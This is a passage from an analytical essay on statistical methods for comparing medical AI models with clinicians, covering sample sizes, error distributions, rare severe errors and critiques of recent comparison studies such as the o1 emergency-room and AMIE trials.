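Research outside medicine has studied what happens when many decision-makers use the same system. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, 2022) describes the risk that the same people get a bad outcome from every decision-maker. It found that shared training data made this more common, while the results for systems built on the same underlying model were mixed. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that a group can make worse decisions overall when everyone relies on one algorithm, even if the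 algorithm is more accurate for each member alone. The paper considers employers and lenders who screen applicants. Patients don't compete with one another for correct advice, so the proof probably doesn't carry over directly.

One advantage of repetition is that developers who discover that a model mishandles a condition can correct it for every patient at once, whereas clinicians who make the same mistake have to be corrected individually. But someone has to notice the error first, and a test that leaves out the condition won't reveal it.

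Even a full distribution of clinicians' overall scores doesn't show whether a second opinion would help. All 100 clinicians in group A fail on 10% of cases, whether they fail on the same ten cases or on different ones. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers need a record of who failed on which case. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, propose that hospitals collect such a record before they adopt a model. In their invented example of 1,000 cases, only the clinician is wrong in 80, only the model in 60, and both in 15. The clinician is therefore wrong in 9.5% of cases and the model in 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 9.5% × 7.5%, or about 0.7%, of cases. In the example, both are wrong in 1.5% of cases, about twice as many.

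In that example, the model could still help a lot as a check, because it is right in 80 of the 95 cases the clinician gets wrong. Another model with the same accuracy could be nearly useless if it failed mostly where clinicians fail. The benefit can also disappear once people rely on the model. Amoei and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which physicians who received incorrect recommendations from a language model lost 14 to 18 percentage points of accuracy, despite 20 hours of training in using AI. If every clinician in group A consulted the same model, their errors would gradually stop being spread out.

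### How uncertain is the mean?

So far the clinicians' mean has been exactly 10%. A real study estimates it from a sample, and without knowing the spread we can't say how far off the estimate might be. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error, which is the standard deviation between clinicians divided by the square root of the number of clinicians tested. With five clinicians, it is zero for group A and 10 ÷ √5, or about 4.5 points, for group B. (This assumes enough cases to measure each clinician exactly. Too few cases would add further uncertainty in both groups.)

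An uncertainty of 4.5 points is enough to reverse the verdict on a model that leads by two points. The table shows what a researcher would find after picking five clinicians from group B at random.

| Weaker clinicians among the five | Chance | Measured mean | Apparent verdict on the 8% model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 5% | Less safe than clinicians |
| One | 42% | 10% | Slightly safer |
| Two or more | 26% | 15% or higher | Much safer |

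In group A, every sample gives 10%. A researcher who tested only one clinician from group B would get either 5% or 30%, neither of which is the true mean. They also couldn't calculate a standard error, because one person's result contains no information about how much clinicians differ.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers who report human performance to include an appropriate measure of its statistical uncertainty. That would be enough for someone who needs only the mean. Researchers must test several clinicians and keep their results separate to calculate the uncertainty, but they don't have to publish the whole distribution.

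### Real doctors, imagined doctors and the choice of figure

Rodman, Zwaan, Olson and Manrai (2025) argue in *NEJM AI* for grounding medical AI benchmarks in human validation. *AusClinBench* (2026), which tested models on Australia's national clinical policy, illustrates the need. The score was 56% on the rules for when doctors need approval to prescribe a subsidised drug. The test had no clinician baseline, and its discussion acknowledges that nobody can yet call 56% better or worse than ordinary practice. Even one average for clinicians would be a great improvement on having nothing.

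Collins observes that researchers test AI against actual human performance, while people debating whether it should replace doctors often compare it with an idealised one. They picture an excellent physician with a good bedside manner, he writes, and not "the distribution of skills and empathy we actually have". He concludes that AI can be better than what patients now get without being great.

Suppose someone objects to the 8% model because a good doctor makes severe errors in only 5% of cases. In group A, Collins would be right to say that this doctor is imaginary. In group B, if workloads are equal, 80 patients in 100 already have such a doctor, so the objection is a sound reason for them not to switch. The mean is 10% in both groups, so it can't be used to tell whether the objection is sound.

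Which figure to ask for depends on the decision at hand:

| Safety question | Human results needed |
|---|---|
| Will there be fewer severe errors if the model replaces everyone, or clinicians drawn at random? | The mean per patient, with its uncertainty |
| Will patients of the better clinicians be worse off? | The distribution |
| Is the model as safe as the weakest clinicians we accept? | The distribution, and a decision about whom to accept |
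| Where should a hospital introduce the model first? | Results for its own clinicians, by name |
| Does the model make more harmful kinds of error? | A separate mean for each kind and severity |
| Would a clinician catch the model's errors, or the model a clinician's? | Results for each case, from both |

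## How many clinicians and cases are enough?

Estimating clinicians' average error rate takes far fewer answers than estimating a model's percentile rank among them, and describing the weakest clinicians can take even more. The last two are harder because good or bad luck on the cases can look like a real difference between clinicians.

### Luck in the cases

Suppose every clinician has a 10% chance of making a severe error on each case, and each answers six cases. (Each of the 101 physicians in NOHARM answered six cases, only two of them without AI.) The chance of making no errors in six cases is 0.9⁶, or 53%, and similar calculations give the chances of the other outcomes.

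| Severe errors in six cases | Measured error rate | Share of clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 53% |
| 1 | 17% | 35% |
| 2 | 33% | 10% |
| 3 or more | 50% or more | 2% |

These clinicians are all equally safe, but some appear perfect and others seem to fail half the time. If the true rate is p and each clinician answers n cases, chance alone gives the measured rates a standard deviation of √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n). Here that is √(0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 6), or about 12 percentage points.

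When clinicians really do differ, the two sources of spread add up:

observed variance = real variance between clinicians + variance from chance

In the earlier example, everyone in group A had an error rate of 10%, while group B had 80 clinicians at 5% and 20 at 30%. The true standard deviations were therefore 0 and 10 percentage points. With six cases per clinician, the observed standard deviations would be about 12 and 15 points, making the groups hard to tell apart. With 100 cases each, they would be about 3 and 10 points, and the difference would be clear.

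Dennstädt and colleagues tested three radiation oncologists, who gave potentially harmful answers to 8%, 14% and 16% of 50 questions. Those rates have a standard deviation of 4.2 points. By the same calculation, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of up to 4.7 points if all three were equally safe, so the results are no evidence that one specialist is safer than another. Three people are also too few to show that specialists are equally safe.

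### How precise is an average?

An average for clinicians is uncertain for two reasons. Other clinicians might have done better or worse, and other cases might have been easier or harder. If every clinician answers equally many cases and every case gets equally many answers, the variance of the mean is

C/c + K/k + R/n

where c is the number of clinicians, k the number of different cases and n the total number of answers. C is the real variance between clinicians, K is the variance in difficulty between cases, and R is everything else, such as a doctor who is good in general but weak on rashes. The square root of the total is the standard error.

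In the earlier example of doctors with severe error rates of 5% or 15%, the total variance was 0.09 and C was 0.0025. If case difficulty accounts for a quarter of the total, K is 0.0225, which leaves 0.065 for R. The quarter is a guess, but it is close to the figures in *Multimodal reasoning agent for enhanced ophthalmic decision-making*, a test of AI systems and trainee eye doctors. Differences between cases accounted for 28% of the variance in its ratings of diagnoses and 21% in its ratings of treatment plans.

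If ten clinicians all answer the same 100 cases, the variance is 0.0025/10 + 0.0225/100 + 0.065/1,000 = 0.00054, and the standard error is 2.3 percentage points. Other ways of collecting 1,000 answers give very different standard errors.

| Design (1,000 answers each) | Different cases | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 clinician answers 1,000 cases | 1,000 | 5.1 points |
| 100 clinicians answer the same 10 cases | 10 | 4.8 points |
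| 10 clinicians answer the same 100 cases | 100 | 2.3 points |
| 100 clinicians answer 10 cases each, and 10 clinicians share each case | 100 | 1.8 points |
| 100 clinicians answer 10 cases each, with no case used twice | 1,000 | 1.1 points |

Using a single clinician is the worst choice, because the C/c term doesn't shrink however many cases they answer. Using a hundred clinicians but only ten cases is hardly better, because those ten cases might be unusually hard. If the model and the clinicians answer the same cases, part of the K/k term cancels when they are compared, since a hard case tends to lower both scores. How much cancels depends on whether the same cases are hard for both.

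Rewording a case adds much less information than writing a new one. Wu and colleagues gave their main models 11 versions of each of 100 cases, or 1,100 items. A model's results on versions of the same case were correlated at 0.5 to 0.85. A standard correction divides the number of items by 1 + 10 × the correlation, so the 1,100 items give only as much information as about 116 to 183 unrelated cases. The team allowed for this by treating all versions of a case as one unit when calculating uncertainty.

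### Why one case says little about the next

Giving each clinician as few cases as possible, as the table might suggest, works for estimating an average but doesn't show how good any individual clinician is. In the 1970s, researchers at Michigan State and McMaster universities watched experienced doctors and students work through problems with simulated patients. *Research in clinical reasoning* (Norman, 2005) recounts that success on one problem poorly predicted success on the next, with correlations of about 0.1 to 0.3. Arthur Elstein called this finding "content specificity", and it is now often called "case specificity". *Assessment in the context of problem-based learning* reports correlations of 0.1 to 0.2 for paper simulations from the 1960s.

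Examiners use these correlations to work out how long a test must be. A score's reliability is the share of its variance between people that reflects real differences. If r is the correlation between scores on two cases and each person answers m cases, reliability is m × r ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r). Examiners commonly want a reliability of at least 0.8 when a career depends on the result.

| Correlation between cases | Reliability with 6 cases | Cases needed for 0.8 |
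|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.72 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 16 |
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 36 |
| 0.037 | 0.19 | 104 |

The last row applies to severe errors scored as yes or no. With the variances assumed above, C ÷ (C + R) is 0.0025 ÷ 0.0675, or 0.037. If each clinician handled six cases, less than a fifth of the variance in their error rates would come from real differences between clinicians.

Real exams fit the formula well. In an intensive care exam in Australia and New Zealand, each candidate assesses two real patients. According to *The reliability of the College of Intensive Care Medicine*, two patients give a reliability of 0.42, and reaching 0.8 would take 11. Adding a patient raises reliability much more than adding an examiner, because examiners accounted for only 3.5% of the variance.

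Researchers disagree about what causes case specificity. *How specific is case specificity?* (2006) analysed three Canadian exams of about 35 written cases each, taken by 6,342 graduating medical students. About 80% of the error variance came from individual questions within a case, and little from the cases themselves. A student who knew which test to order might still choose the wrong drug for the same patient. For a fixed exam time, two or three questions per case gave the most reliable scores. In *Case Specificity*, Kreiter and Bergus ask whether the phenomenon is partly an artefact of imprecise measurement.

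For medical AI, this is a reason to use rubrics that score many actions per case, because they probably provide more information about each answer than a single verdict of "safe" or "unsafe". Counting severe errors still requires many cases.

Borgohain and Mariathas point out that the 80% is close to the 81.8% of variance in HealthBench that neither the physician nor the criterion explained. This may be a coincidence, because the Canadian figure describes test takers and HealthBench's describes graders.

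### How certain is a percentile rank?

A model that beats 8 of 10 clinicians has a measured percentile rank of 80%. If the ten are a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for its true rank among all such clinicians is about 44% to 97%. So a model reported as "better than 80% of doctors" may be worse than the typical doctor. For a model that beats 80 of 100, the interval is about 71% to 87%. Halving the width of the interval takes roughly four times as many clinicians.

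Those ranges assume that each clinician answered enough cases to estimate their true error rate accurately. With few cases per clinician, the model's rank can be badly wrong however many clinicians take part. The table shows the rank a researcher should expect to measure for a model that makes severe errors in 8% of cases. It assumes that the model's error rate is known exactly and that all cases are equally hard, and it counts ties against the model.

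| | True rank | Six cases per clinician | 100 cases per clinician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 100% | 47% | 68% |
| Group B | 20% | 39% | 25% |

Every clinician in group A is less safe than the model, but 53% of them complete six cases without an error and appear safer. The model therefore appears safer than only 47% of the group, when the true figure is 100%. Recruiting 10,000 clinicians would only make the 47% estimate more precise. Using 100 cases per clinician reduces the estimation error, but it remains large in group A because the clinicians' true error rates are close to the model's.

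### Rare severe errors

Observing no severe errors in a small study is only weak evidence of safety. If the true rate of severe errors is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So after n cases with no severe errors, a true rate of up to about 3/n remains plausible, which is known as the rule of three. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 cases without a severe error, and ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000.

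*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's medical chatbot AMIE at a primary care clinic in Boston. Before an urgent appointment, patients talked to AMIE, which took a history and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with the clinician. A physician watched every conversation live and had orders to stop it for potential clinical harm, immediate concern about harm to the patient or others, serious distress caused by the AI, or a patient's request to end it. One hundred patients finished the conversation, 98 of them also attended the appointment, and the physicians never stopped a conversation. *The Lancet* has since published the study, which Google announced in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026).

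With no stops among 98 patients, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 3%, or three stops in every 100 conversations. But after 50 conversations, the researchers switched AMIE to a smaller, faster underlying model to reduce delays. Each version therefore had only about 50 conversations without a stop, so its rate could plausibly be as high as about 6%. These limits apply only to similar patients, because the clinic excluded emergencies, known pregnancies and mental health complaints.

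The count depends on what qualifies as an event. Brodeur and colleagues report that supervisors interjected three times without stopping the conversation. They checked for a possible emergency, clarified when the patient should seek emergency care, and corrected AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come. Three events in 100 conversations are compatible with a true rate of up to about 8%. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that supervisors corrected or added to as many as six conversations, which would raise the limit to between 11% and 12%.

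The study also didn't measure how often the same rules would have required a safety stop when the clinic's own staff took histories. If that rate were 1%, a chatbot with twice that rate would still have a 14% chance of getting through 98 conversations without a stop (0.98⁹⁸). Physicians who rated management plans without knowing their source found no significant difference in safety between AMIE's plans and those of the clinic's clinicians. But patients never saw AMIE's plans, and failing to find a difference in 98 cases doesn't show that there is none.

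Comparing two low rates takes far more cases than setting an upper limit on one. A researcher needs about 2,300 independent cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 1% and 2% at the usual 5% significance level.

### Every reader reads every case

Radiologists have dealt with these problems for decades, because a new scanner may help one radiologist and not another. They typically use a multi-reader, multi-case design, in which a group of radiologists ("readers") interprets a set of images with each technology being compared. According to *G4 & the balanced metric family*, the US Food and Drug Administration often recommends this design for validating new devices, and studies commonly keep the experts who set the reference standard separate from the readers.

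*Expanding to Arbitrary Study Designs* (2023) defines a fully crossed study as one in which all the readers read all the cases with both technologies. One reader can't then look better than another just by happening to get easier cases. The researcher also has a record of who failed on which case.

Readers who see the same case twice may remember it. *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* describes two common precautions: showing the images in random order and leaving at least a month between readings of the same case. Wu and colleagues avoided the problem by giving each physician different cases with and without AI. A study that only compares unaided clinicians with a model also avoids it, since each clinician answers each case once.

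A fully crossed study with 100 clinicians and 100 cases needs 10,000 answers. A split-plot design reduces the work by dividing the cases among the readers. *Evaluating the resolution of AI-based accelerated MR reconstruction* (2026) used this design to compare human readers with a program that judges image detail in their place. The researchers calculated that four readers would each have to read 160 cases, or 640 in all, with no case read twice. This is efficient for comparing averages, but when only one person has read a case, it is hard to tell whether a mistake reflects a weak reader or a hard case. A compromise is to divide the clinicians into groups and have everyone in a group answer the same cases.

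Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, describe software that calculates how large a multireader study must be. They advise using at least four readers, and preferably more, if the results are meant to apply to other readers and cases. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, which quotes this advice, used 17 readers and 500 cases.

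Four readers may be enough to compare averages, but they give a very imprecise estimate of the spread between clinicians. Suppose four clinicians answer so many cases that their true error rates are known, and those rates have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If error rates across the profession follow a bell curve, the standard deviation for all clinicians could be from about 3 to 19 points. With 100 clinicians and the same observed standard deviation, the range would be 4.4 to 5.8 points.

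### Mixed-effects models

When clinicians answer only some of the cases, a raw error rate is unfair to anyone who got hard ones. A statistical method called a mixed-effects model corrects for this. It splits each score into parts, as Borgohain and Mariathas did with HealthBench's grades. The parts are an adjustment for the clinician, an adjustment for the case, and an effect for anything the researcher wants to test. The effects being tested are called "fixed" and the adjustments "random", meaning that the method treats the clinicians and cases as draws from larger populations and estimates how widely each population varies. The method can separate the two adjustments only if different clinicians answer some of the same cases.

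Wu and colleagues analysed their trial this way, with fixed effects for AI access, specialty, years in practice and other characteristics, and random effects for physicians and cases.

Mixed-effects models also pull extreme results towards the average, especially when there are few cases. With the variances assumed earlier, six cases give a reliability of 0.19. A clinician with no errors in six cases would get an estimated error rate of about 8% instead of 0% (10% − 0.19 × 10 points), and one with three errors would get about 17.5% instead of 50%. These estimates are much better guesses than the raw rates about how the two would perform on the next 100 cases.

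A researcher can also use the estimated spread to work out a model's rank without ranking individuals by their raw scores. But the usual method assumes that clinicians' adjustments follow a bell curve, and that assumption can distort the results most in the tail. A bell curve with group B's mean and standard deviation, both 10%, would put about 2% of clinicians at an error rate of 30% or more, whereas the true share is 20%.

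### A worked design for three aims

The following designs use the same assumed variances as before, except where stated. A pilot study should replace those assumptions with measured values.

The best way to estimate clinicians' mean severe error rate is to spread the answers over many people and many cases. For example, 50 clinicians could each answer 20 cases from a pool of 200, so that five people answer each case. The variance of the estimated mean would be 0.0025/50 + 0.0225/200 + 0.065/1,000, or 0.00023. The standard error would therefore be 1.5 percentage points, and the estimate would be accurate to within about 3 points. Doubling the number of clinicians, with the same 1,000 answers and 200 cases, would only reduce the standard error to about 1.4 points.

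A percentile rank accurate to within about 10 points requires at least 100 clinicians, each answering enough cases for a reliable score. Scoring severe errors reliably takes about 100 cases per clinician, or 10,000 answers in total, which few research teams could afford. A graded rubric score might need only 20 cases per clinician, which would give a reliability of 0.83 if the correlation between cases were 0.2. Five groups of 20 clinicians could each answer a different set of 20 cases, making 2,000 answers to 100 cases, and the researcher would compare the model with each clinician on that clinician's cases. However, this ranks the model on the general quality of its advice, and a model could rank well on quality and still make more severe errors than most clinicians.

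To study the tail, a researcher has to recruit some of the weakest clinicians and then identify them. Suppose that 95% of clinicians make severe errors in 10% of cases and the other 5% do so in 30%. A random sample of ten clinicians has a 60% chance of missing the weaker group entirely. The rule of three applies to clinicians as well as to cases, so reducing that chance to 5% takes about 60 clinicians.

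Identifying the weaker clinicians takes many cases. With six cases each, flagging anyone who made two or more errors would catch 58% of the weaker clinicians and wrongly flag 11% of the others. Because the others far outnumber them, about four in five of those flagged would be false alarms. With 100 cases each, flagging anyone who made 20 or more errors would catch 99% of the weaker clinicians and wrongly flag 0.2% of the others.

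Testing 200 clinicians on 100 cases each would take 20,000 answers, but testing them in two stages would take about 6,700. All 200 first answer 20 cases, and only those with four or more errors answer another 80. On average, about nine of the ten weaker clinicians and 25 of the other 190 would reach the second stage. The researcher should estimate these clinicians' error rates from the 80 new cases alone, because some of them reached the second stage through bad luck on the first 20.

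| Aim | Clinicians | Cases per clinician | Total answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean severe error rate, to within about 3 points | 50 | 20 | 1,000 |
| Percentile rank on a graded score, to within about 10 points | 100 | 20 | 2,000 |
| Percentile rank on severe errors, to within about 10 points | 100 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Error rates of the weakest 5% | 200 | 20, then 80 more for about 34 of them | About 6,700 |

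## Which clinicians, working under which conditions, make a fair comparison?

Recruiting more clinicians makes a baseline more precise, but it can still mislead if they are the wrong clinicians or are working in a way they normally wouldn't. Both problems arise in the best-known recent comparison of a language model with doctors, *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026). The paper, published in *Science*, describes six experiments with OpenAI's o1 models, which newer models have since replaced. It reports that the model outperformed physicians in all six, and puts the number of physicians in the hundreds.

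### Who the physicians were

The physicians differed from one experiment to the next.

| Task | Physicians in the comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnose puzzle cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | Internists from an earlier Google study, for 101 of the 143 cases | Model ahead on its first diagnosis and on its first ten |
| Write up the reasoning for 20 virtual patients | Attending (fully trained) physicians and residents from an earlier study | Perfect scores for 78 of the model's 80 answers, 28 of 80 from attendings and 16 of 72 from residents |
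| Plan care in five cases | 92 physicians from the second trial by Goh and colleagues | Median of 89% for the model and 34% for physicians without GPT-4 |
| Diagnose six cases | 50 physicians from the first trial by Goh and colleagues | Median of 97% for the model and 74% for physicians without GPT-4 |
| Estimate the probability of disease | The 553 practitioners surveyed by Morgan and colleagues | Model closer to the evidence on most estimates |
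| Suggest diagnoses for 76 emergency-room patients | Two attending internists | At triage, 67.1% for the model, 55.3% and 50.0% for the internists |

Aldo Faisal of Imperial College London called the evaluation exemplary and praised its "many physician baselines" in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* (2026). Most of the clinicians in those baselines, however, are the 553 practitioners in Morgan and colleagues' survey, published in 2021, who only estimated probabilities. Only the two internists took their test alongside the model. Co-author Thomas Buckley nevertheless called the emergency-room experiment the "most important" of the six, Smithsonian magazine reports. The attendings' 80 answers cover four stages for each of 20 virtual patients, so each stage has only one attending's answer, which cannot show how much attendings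 differ.

"Outperformed in all six" is also a generous summary. On the six diagnostic cases, the model's estimated lead over physicians without GPT-4 was 20.2 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.4 to 40.9, so the data are compatible with no lead at all. One part of the virtual-patient experiment comes closest to measuring safety, by counting how many of the diagnoses a doctor must not miss appeared on the first list. The model's median was 92%, not significantly higher than that of attendings or residents, though with 18 or fewer answers per group, the test could have detected only a large difference. The model also did worse than the practitioners on one of the probability questions. In their preprint, Brodeur and colleagues give its median estimate of the probability of a urinary infection after a positive culture as 90%, even further from the truth than the practitioners'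 80%.

### Two internists and 76 patients

Much of the emergency-room experiment's design is excellent. Brodeur and colleagues drew patients at random from two weeks of admissions at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. They gave o1 and two internists the notes available at three moments: on arrival, after an emergency doctor's assessment, and on admission to a ward or intensive care. At each moment, all three listed up to five possible diagnoses. Two other attendings, who had already worked out the final diagnoses from the full records, graded the lists. Software put the lists into the same format to hide who had written them. When asked to guess the writer, one grader answered "can't tell" 84% of the time and the other 94%.

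A list counted as correct if it contained the right diagnosis or something very close to it. The results below are converted from percentages to numbers of patients.

| Successful lists (of 76) | o1 | Internist 1 | Internist 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On arrival | 51 | 42 | 38 |
| After the emergency doctor's assessment | 55 | 47 | 40 |
| On admission | 62 | 60 | 53 |

o1 came first every time. But on admission, the two internists were seven patients apart, while o1 was only two ahead of the better one. The size of its lead therefore depended on who took part, as it did with the eight physicians in Warsaw. Comparing o1 with two internists also can't establish where it ranks among internists in general. A model exactly as good as the median internist would have a one-in-four chance (0.5 × 0.5) of beating two internists picked at random, even if the test measured everyone perfectly.

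No emergency doctors took part in the comparison behind news headlines that AI had beaten them. NPR and TechCrunch changed their headlines after Panthagani (2026) pointed this out in *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?*. Panthagani, who is training in emergency medicine, also objects to the measure, because an emergency doctor's first job is to find out whether the patient has something that could kill them. If someone arrives with chest pain and the doctor may list only five diagnoses, the list will favour heart attacks and other dangerous conditions over heartburn, even if heartburn is more likely.

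Emergency doctors might therefore have scored lower than the internists while missing fewer emergencies. Replacing the internists with emergency doctors could make the model look even better without making the comparison any more informative about safety. Choosing the right clinicians only helps if the test scores them on what they are trying to do. Panthagani proposes counting missed deadly diagnoses.

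Two other details limit what we can conclude about triage from the experiment. At this hospital, a nurse decides how quickly an arriving patient needs a doctor, so neither internists nor emergency doctors are the obvious comparison for that decision. All 76 patients went on to a medical ward or intensive care, so the experiment can't show how often the model would have raised a false alarm about patients who went home.

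### Long lists, old scores and a shrinking gap

A longer critique, *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks* (2026), also appeared as a letter on the *Science* website. It makes three objections, some stronger than others.

According to the letter, the scoring rewards long lists. The management rubric didn't deduct points for wrong answers, and for one question about unexplained weight loss it offered 19 points across 22 items. A scan of the abdomen earned one point, the same as asking whether the patient had enough to eat. This probably helped o1-preview, the version tested here, but it is unlikely to explain the whole gap between 89% and 34%. GPT-4 could write just as much under the same rubric, and its median was only 42%. The count of must-not-miss diagnoses also rewards long lists, yet the model had no significant lead there. In the emergency room,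 nobody could list more than five diagnoses, and the model still came first.

The objection matters more for judging safety than for judging who reasons better. o1-preview proposed more than 30 tests, including a bone marrow biopsy, for a patient who turned out to have Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the bowel. The graders scored the plan as "helpful", one step below the top mark. The scoring did not account for the potential harm of commission from a needless biopsy.

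According to the letter, the model's advantage in the emergency room also fades as more information becomes available, until o1 and the internists are "equivalent at admission". o1's lead over Internist 1 did shrink, from nine patients on arrival to two on admission. Its lead over Internist 2 went from 13 patients to 15 and then to nine. But o1 failed on 66% as many patients as Internist 2 on arrival and 61% as many on admission, so by that measure its advantage didn't fade. The differences on admission weren't statistically significant, but 76 patients are too few to establish equivalence.

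Panthagani suggests the gap may instead have shrunk because internists normally take over at admission, so by then they were doing their usual job. The study can't separate the effect of more information from that of familiar work because both changed together. Having emergency doctors read the same notes could have separated the two.

The third objection concerns historical comparators, which are clinician results taken from an earlier study instead of collected alongside the model's. Five of the six experiments used them. Contrary to the letter's introduction, the earlier physicians answered the same cases as the model, and Brodeur and colleagues reused the earlier rubrics. But the graders and the date were different. In the management and diagnostic experiments, the new graders scored only the model's answers, so they had every reason to know that the model had written them.

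Lenient grading could plausibly explain much of a 20-point lead on six diagnostic cases. It would have to be extraordinarily lenient to explain the adjusted 48.4-point lead on the management cases (confidence interval 38.3 to 58.5). Researchers who reuse old results could check for this bias by mixing a sample of the physicians' earlier answers with the model's and having the same graders score them all without knowing the source.

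Historical comparators also reflect the conditions of their time. The management trial, published as *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), assigned its physicians to groups between November 2023 and April 2024. Doctors now have different tools, although medicine itself has hardly changed since then.

### Specialty and seniority

The Boston comparison is not the only one to use physicians from the wrong specialty. The supplement to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* lists a simulated emergency department in which AI diagnosed 87.8% of cases correctly, compared with 78.1% for ten physicians. Those physicians came from internal medicine, radiology, and the treatment of blood disorders and cancer.

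Even within the right specialty, whether a model outperforms physicians can depend on their seniority. In *LiveClin*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) turned recent case reports into series of multiple-choice questions that follow a patient from first visit to long-term care. A case counts as correct only if every answer in it is right. Physicians of two ranks answered 100 of the 1,407 cases. Chief physicians, the most senior, scored highest, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3, then attending physicians, then the other models.

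The margins were slim. The best model got 35.7% of cases right, and a score near 35% on 100 cases has a standard error of almost five points, so another 100 cases might have changed the order. The word "attending" also means different things in different countries. In the Chinese ranking system that Wang and colleagues used, an attending is two grades below a chief, whereas American hospitals use the word for any fully trained physician. Two studies that both report results for "attendings" may therefore have tested physicians of quite different seniority.

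Seniority matters much less when the model performs far better or far worse than all the clinicians. On Brodeur and colleagues' virtual patients, 98% of the model's answers were perfect, compared with 35% of the attendings' and 22% of the residents', so the model would have come out ahead of either group. Combining the groups would still have been a mistake, because the combined figure of 29% depends on how many of each the researchers happened to recruit. A distribution that mixes ranks has the same weakness, because its spread also depends partly on who was recruited.

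### Country and setting

The Kenyan study, *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, tested 51 doctors, 27 of whom had less than a year's experience. Six family physicians graded the doctors' advice and that of five models from 1 to 5, where higher is safer. The doctors averaged 3.68 for the likelihood of harm, against 4.54 to 4.81 for the models, and the gap was wider for the extent of harm.

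The researchers recruited new graduates because doctors early in their careers routinely supervise nurses in Kenya's public clinics, and are often the doctors those nurses can ask. New graduates are therefore a fair baseline for whether a nurse would get safer advice from a model than from the doctor she can reach today, although they may seem easy to beat. Testing whether a model is as safe as an experienced Kenyan family physician requires a second baseline. The six graders, who each had 10 to 16 years' experience, could have provided it by answering some of the cases themselves. Neither baseline would settle whether the model is safe enough for patients in Boston, who would otherwise get different care.

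Clinicians' performance in a given setting also includes their poor answers. Before comparing the doctors with the models, the researchers discarded 231 of the doctors' answers as incomplete or of low quality, about 4% of the total. They later left out another 15 from the sample of 507 because these didn't match the nurse's question. These exclusions are reasonable for comparing typical answers, but they remove some of the worst answers, which matter for safety because a nurse who gets a hurried, useless answer can't discard it. If severe errors occur in a few percent of cases, excluding the worst 4% of answers could hide many of them. The paper describes no similar filter for the models' answers.

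### Equal instructions

The Kenyan doctors and the models also had different instructions. The doctors were asked to respond as if advising a front-line nurse, and they wrote by hand, usually for 10 to 15 minutes per case. Each model was prompted to act as a professor of primary healthcare and to draw on local guidelines. The doctors' median answer was 100 words, while the models' medians ranged from 377 to 1,015 words.

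The researchers acknowledge that the two tasks weren't equivalent. They describe the doctors' task as giving practical advice to a colleague and the models' as a test of the best a model can do. This difference matters most for omissions, where the doctors averaged 2.58 and the models at least 4.16. A doctor loses marks for not mentioning a temperature check, even if they left it out because they assumed a trained nurse would do it. The graders gave both groups about 4.3 for avoiding unnecessary content, but a nurse with a full waiting room may not read a 1,000-word answer.

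A fairer version would ask the doctors and the models for the same thing, such as a note of up to 150 words telling the nurse what to do now and which signs should make her send the patient to hospital. The doctors would then know to include obvious advice, and the word limit would make the models choose what mattered most.

Effort is harder to equalise. In *Enumeration Versus Reasoning*, the o1 models ran at a high reasoning setting and could produce up to 65,536 tokens (fragments of words) per answer. The physicians in Goh and colleagues' first trial had an hour for up to six cases. Tokens can't be converted into minutes of a doctor's time, so it is probably sensible to give each side the time or tokens it would have in practice.

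### Reference books, colleagues and search engines

A "fair" comparison can mean that both sides work under equal conditions or that each works under its normal ones, and these can conflict. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, shows how much the two can differ. The researchers turned 304 puzzle cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into interactive exercises. A physician or an AI system started with two or three sentences about the patient, asked questions, ordered tests and committed to a diagnosis. American and British generalists, with a median of 12 years' experience, were right 20% of the time. Microsoft's system, in which one language model plays a panel of five doctors, was right about 80% of the time.

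The physicians worked without search engines, reference books or colleagues, because a search could turn up the published case and its answer. This restriction also makes it possible to compare how many rare cases the physicians and the system can solve from memory. But a generalist who suspects a rare tumour will normally look it up and then refer the patient to a specialist. The 20% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often such a patient would go undiagnosed. A patient choosing between the system and a doctor needs to know how well the doctor does when able to consult references and colleagues.

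Clinicians also normally work within a budget. OpenAI's o3, without Microsoft's additions, was right in 78.6% of cases but ordered tests and visits costing about $7,850 per patient, against $2,963 for the physicians. Doctors who could order that many tests might also have got more cases right. Spending can't explain the whole gap, though, because one version of Microsoft's system reached 79.9% at $2,397 per patient.

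Unequal conditions sometimes favour the humans. According to NEJM Clinician, physicians in Google's study of the same type of puzzle saw test results that the model did not, and the model still outperformed them. This disadvantage makes the model's lead more convincing.

### Unfamiliar text chat

Google also ran three trials in which primary care physicians and an AI system consulted with actors playing patients. The supplement to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* summarises them.

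| Physicians | Measure | Physicians' result | AI's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | First diagnosis correct | 66% | 78% |
| 19 | Correct diagnosis among the first three | 68% | 80% |
| 21 | Management plan appropriate after the first visit | 72% | 95% |

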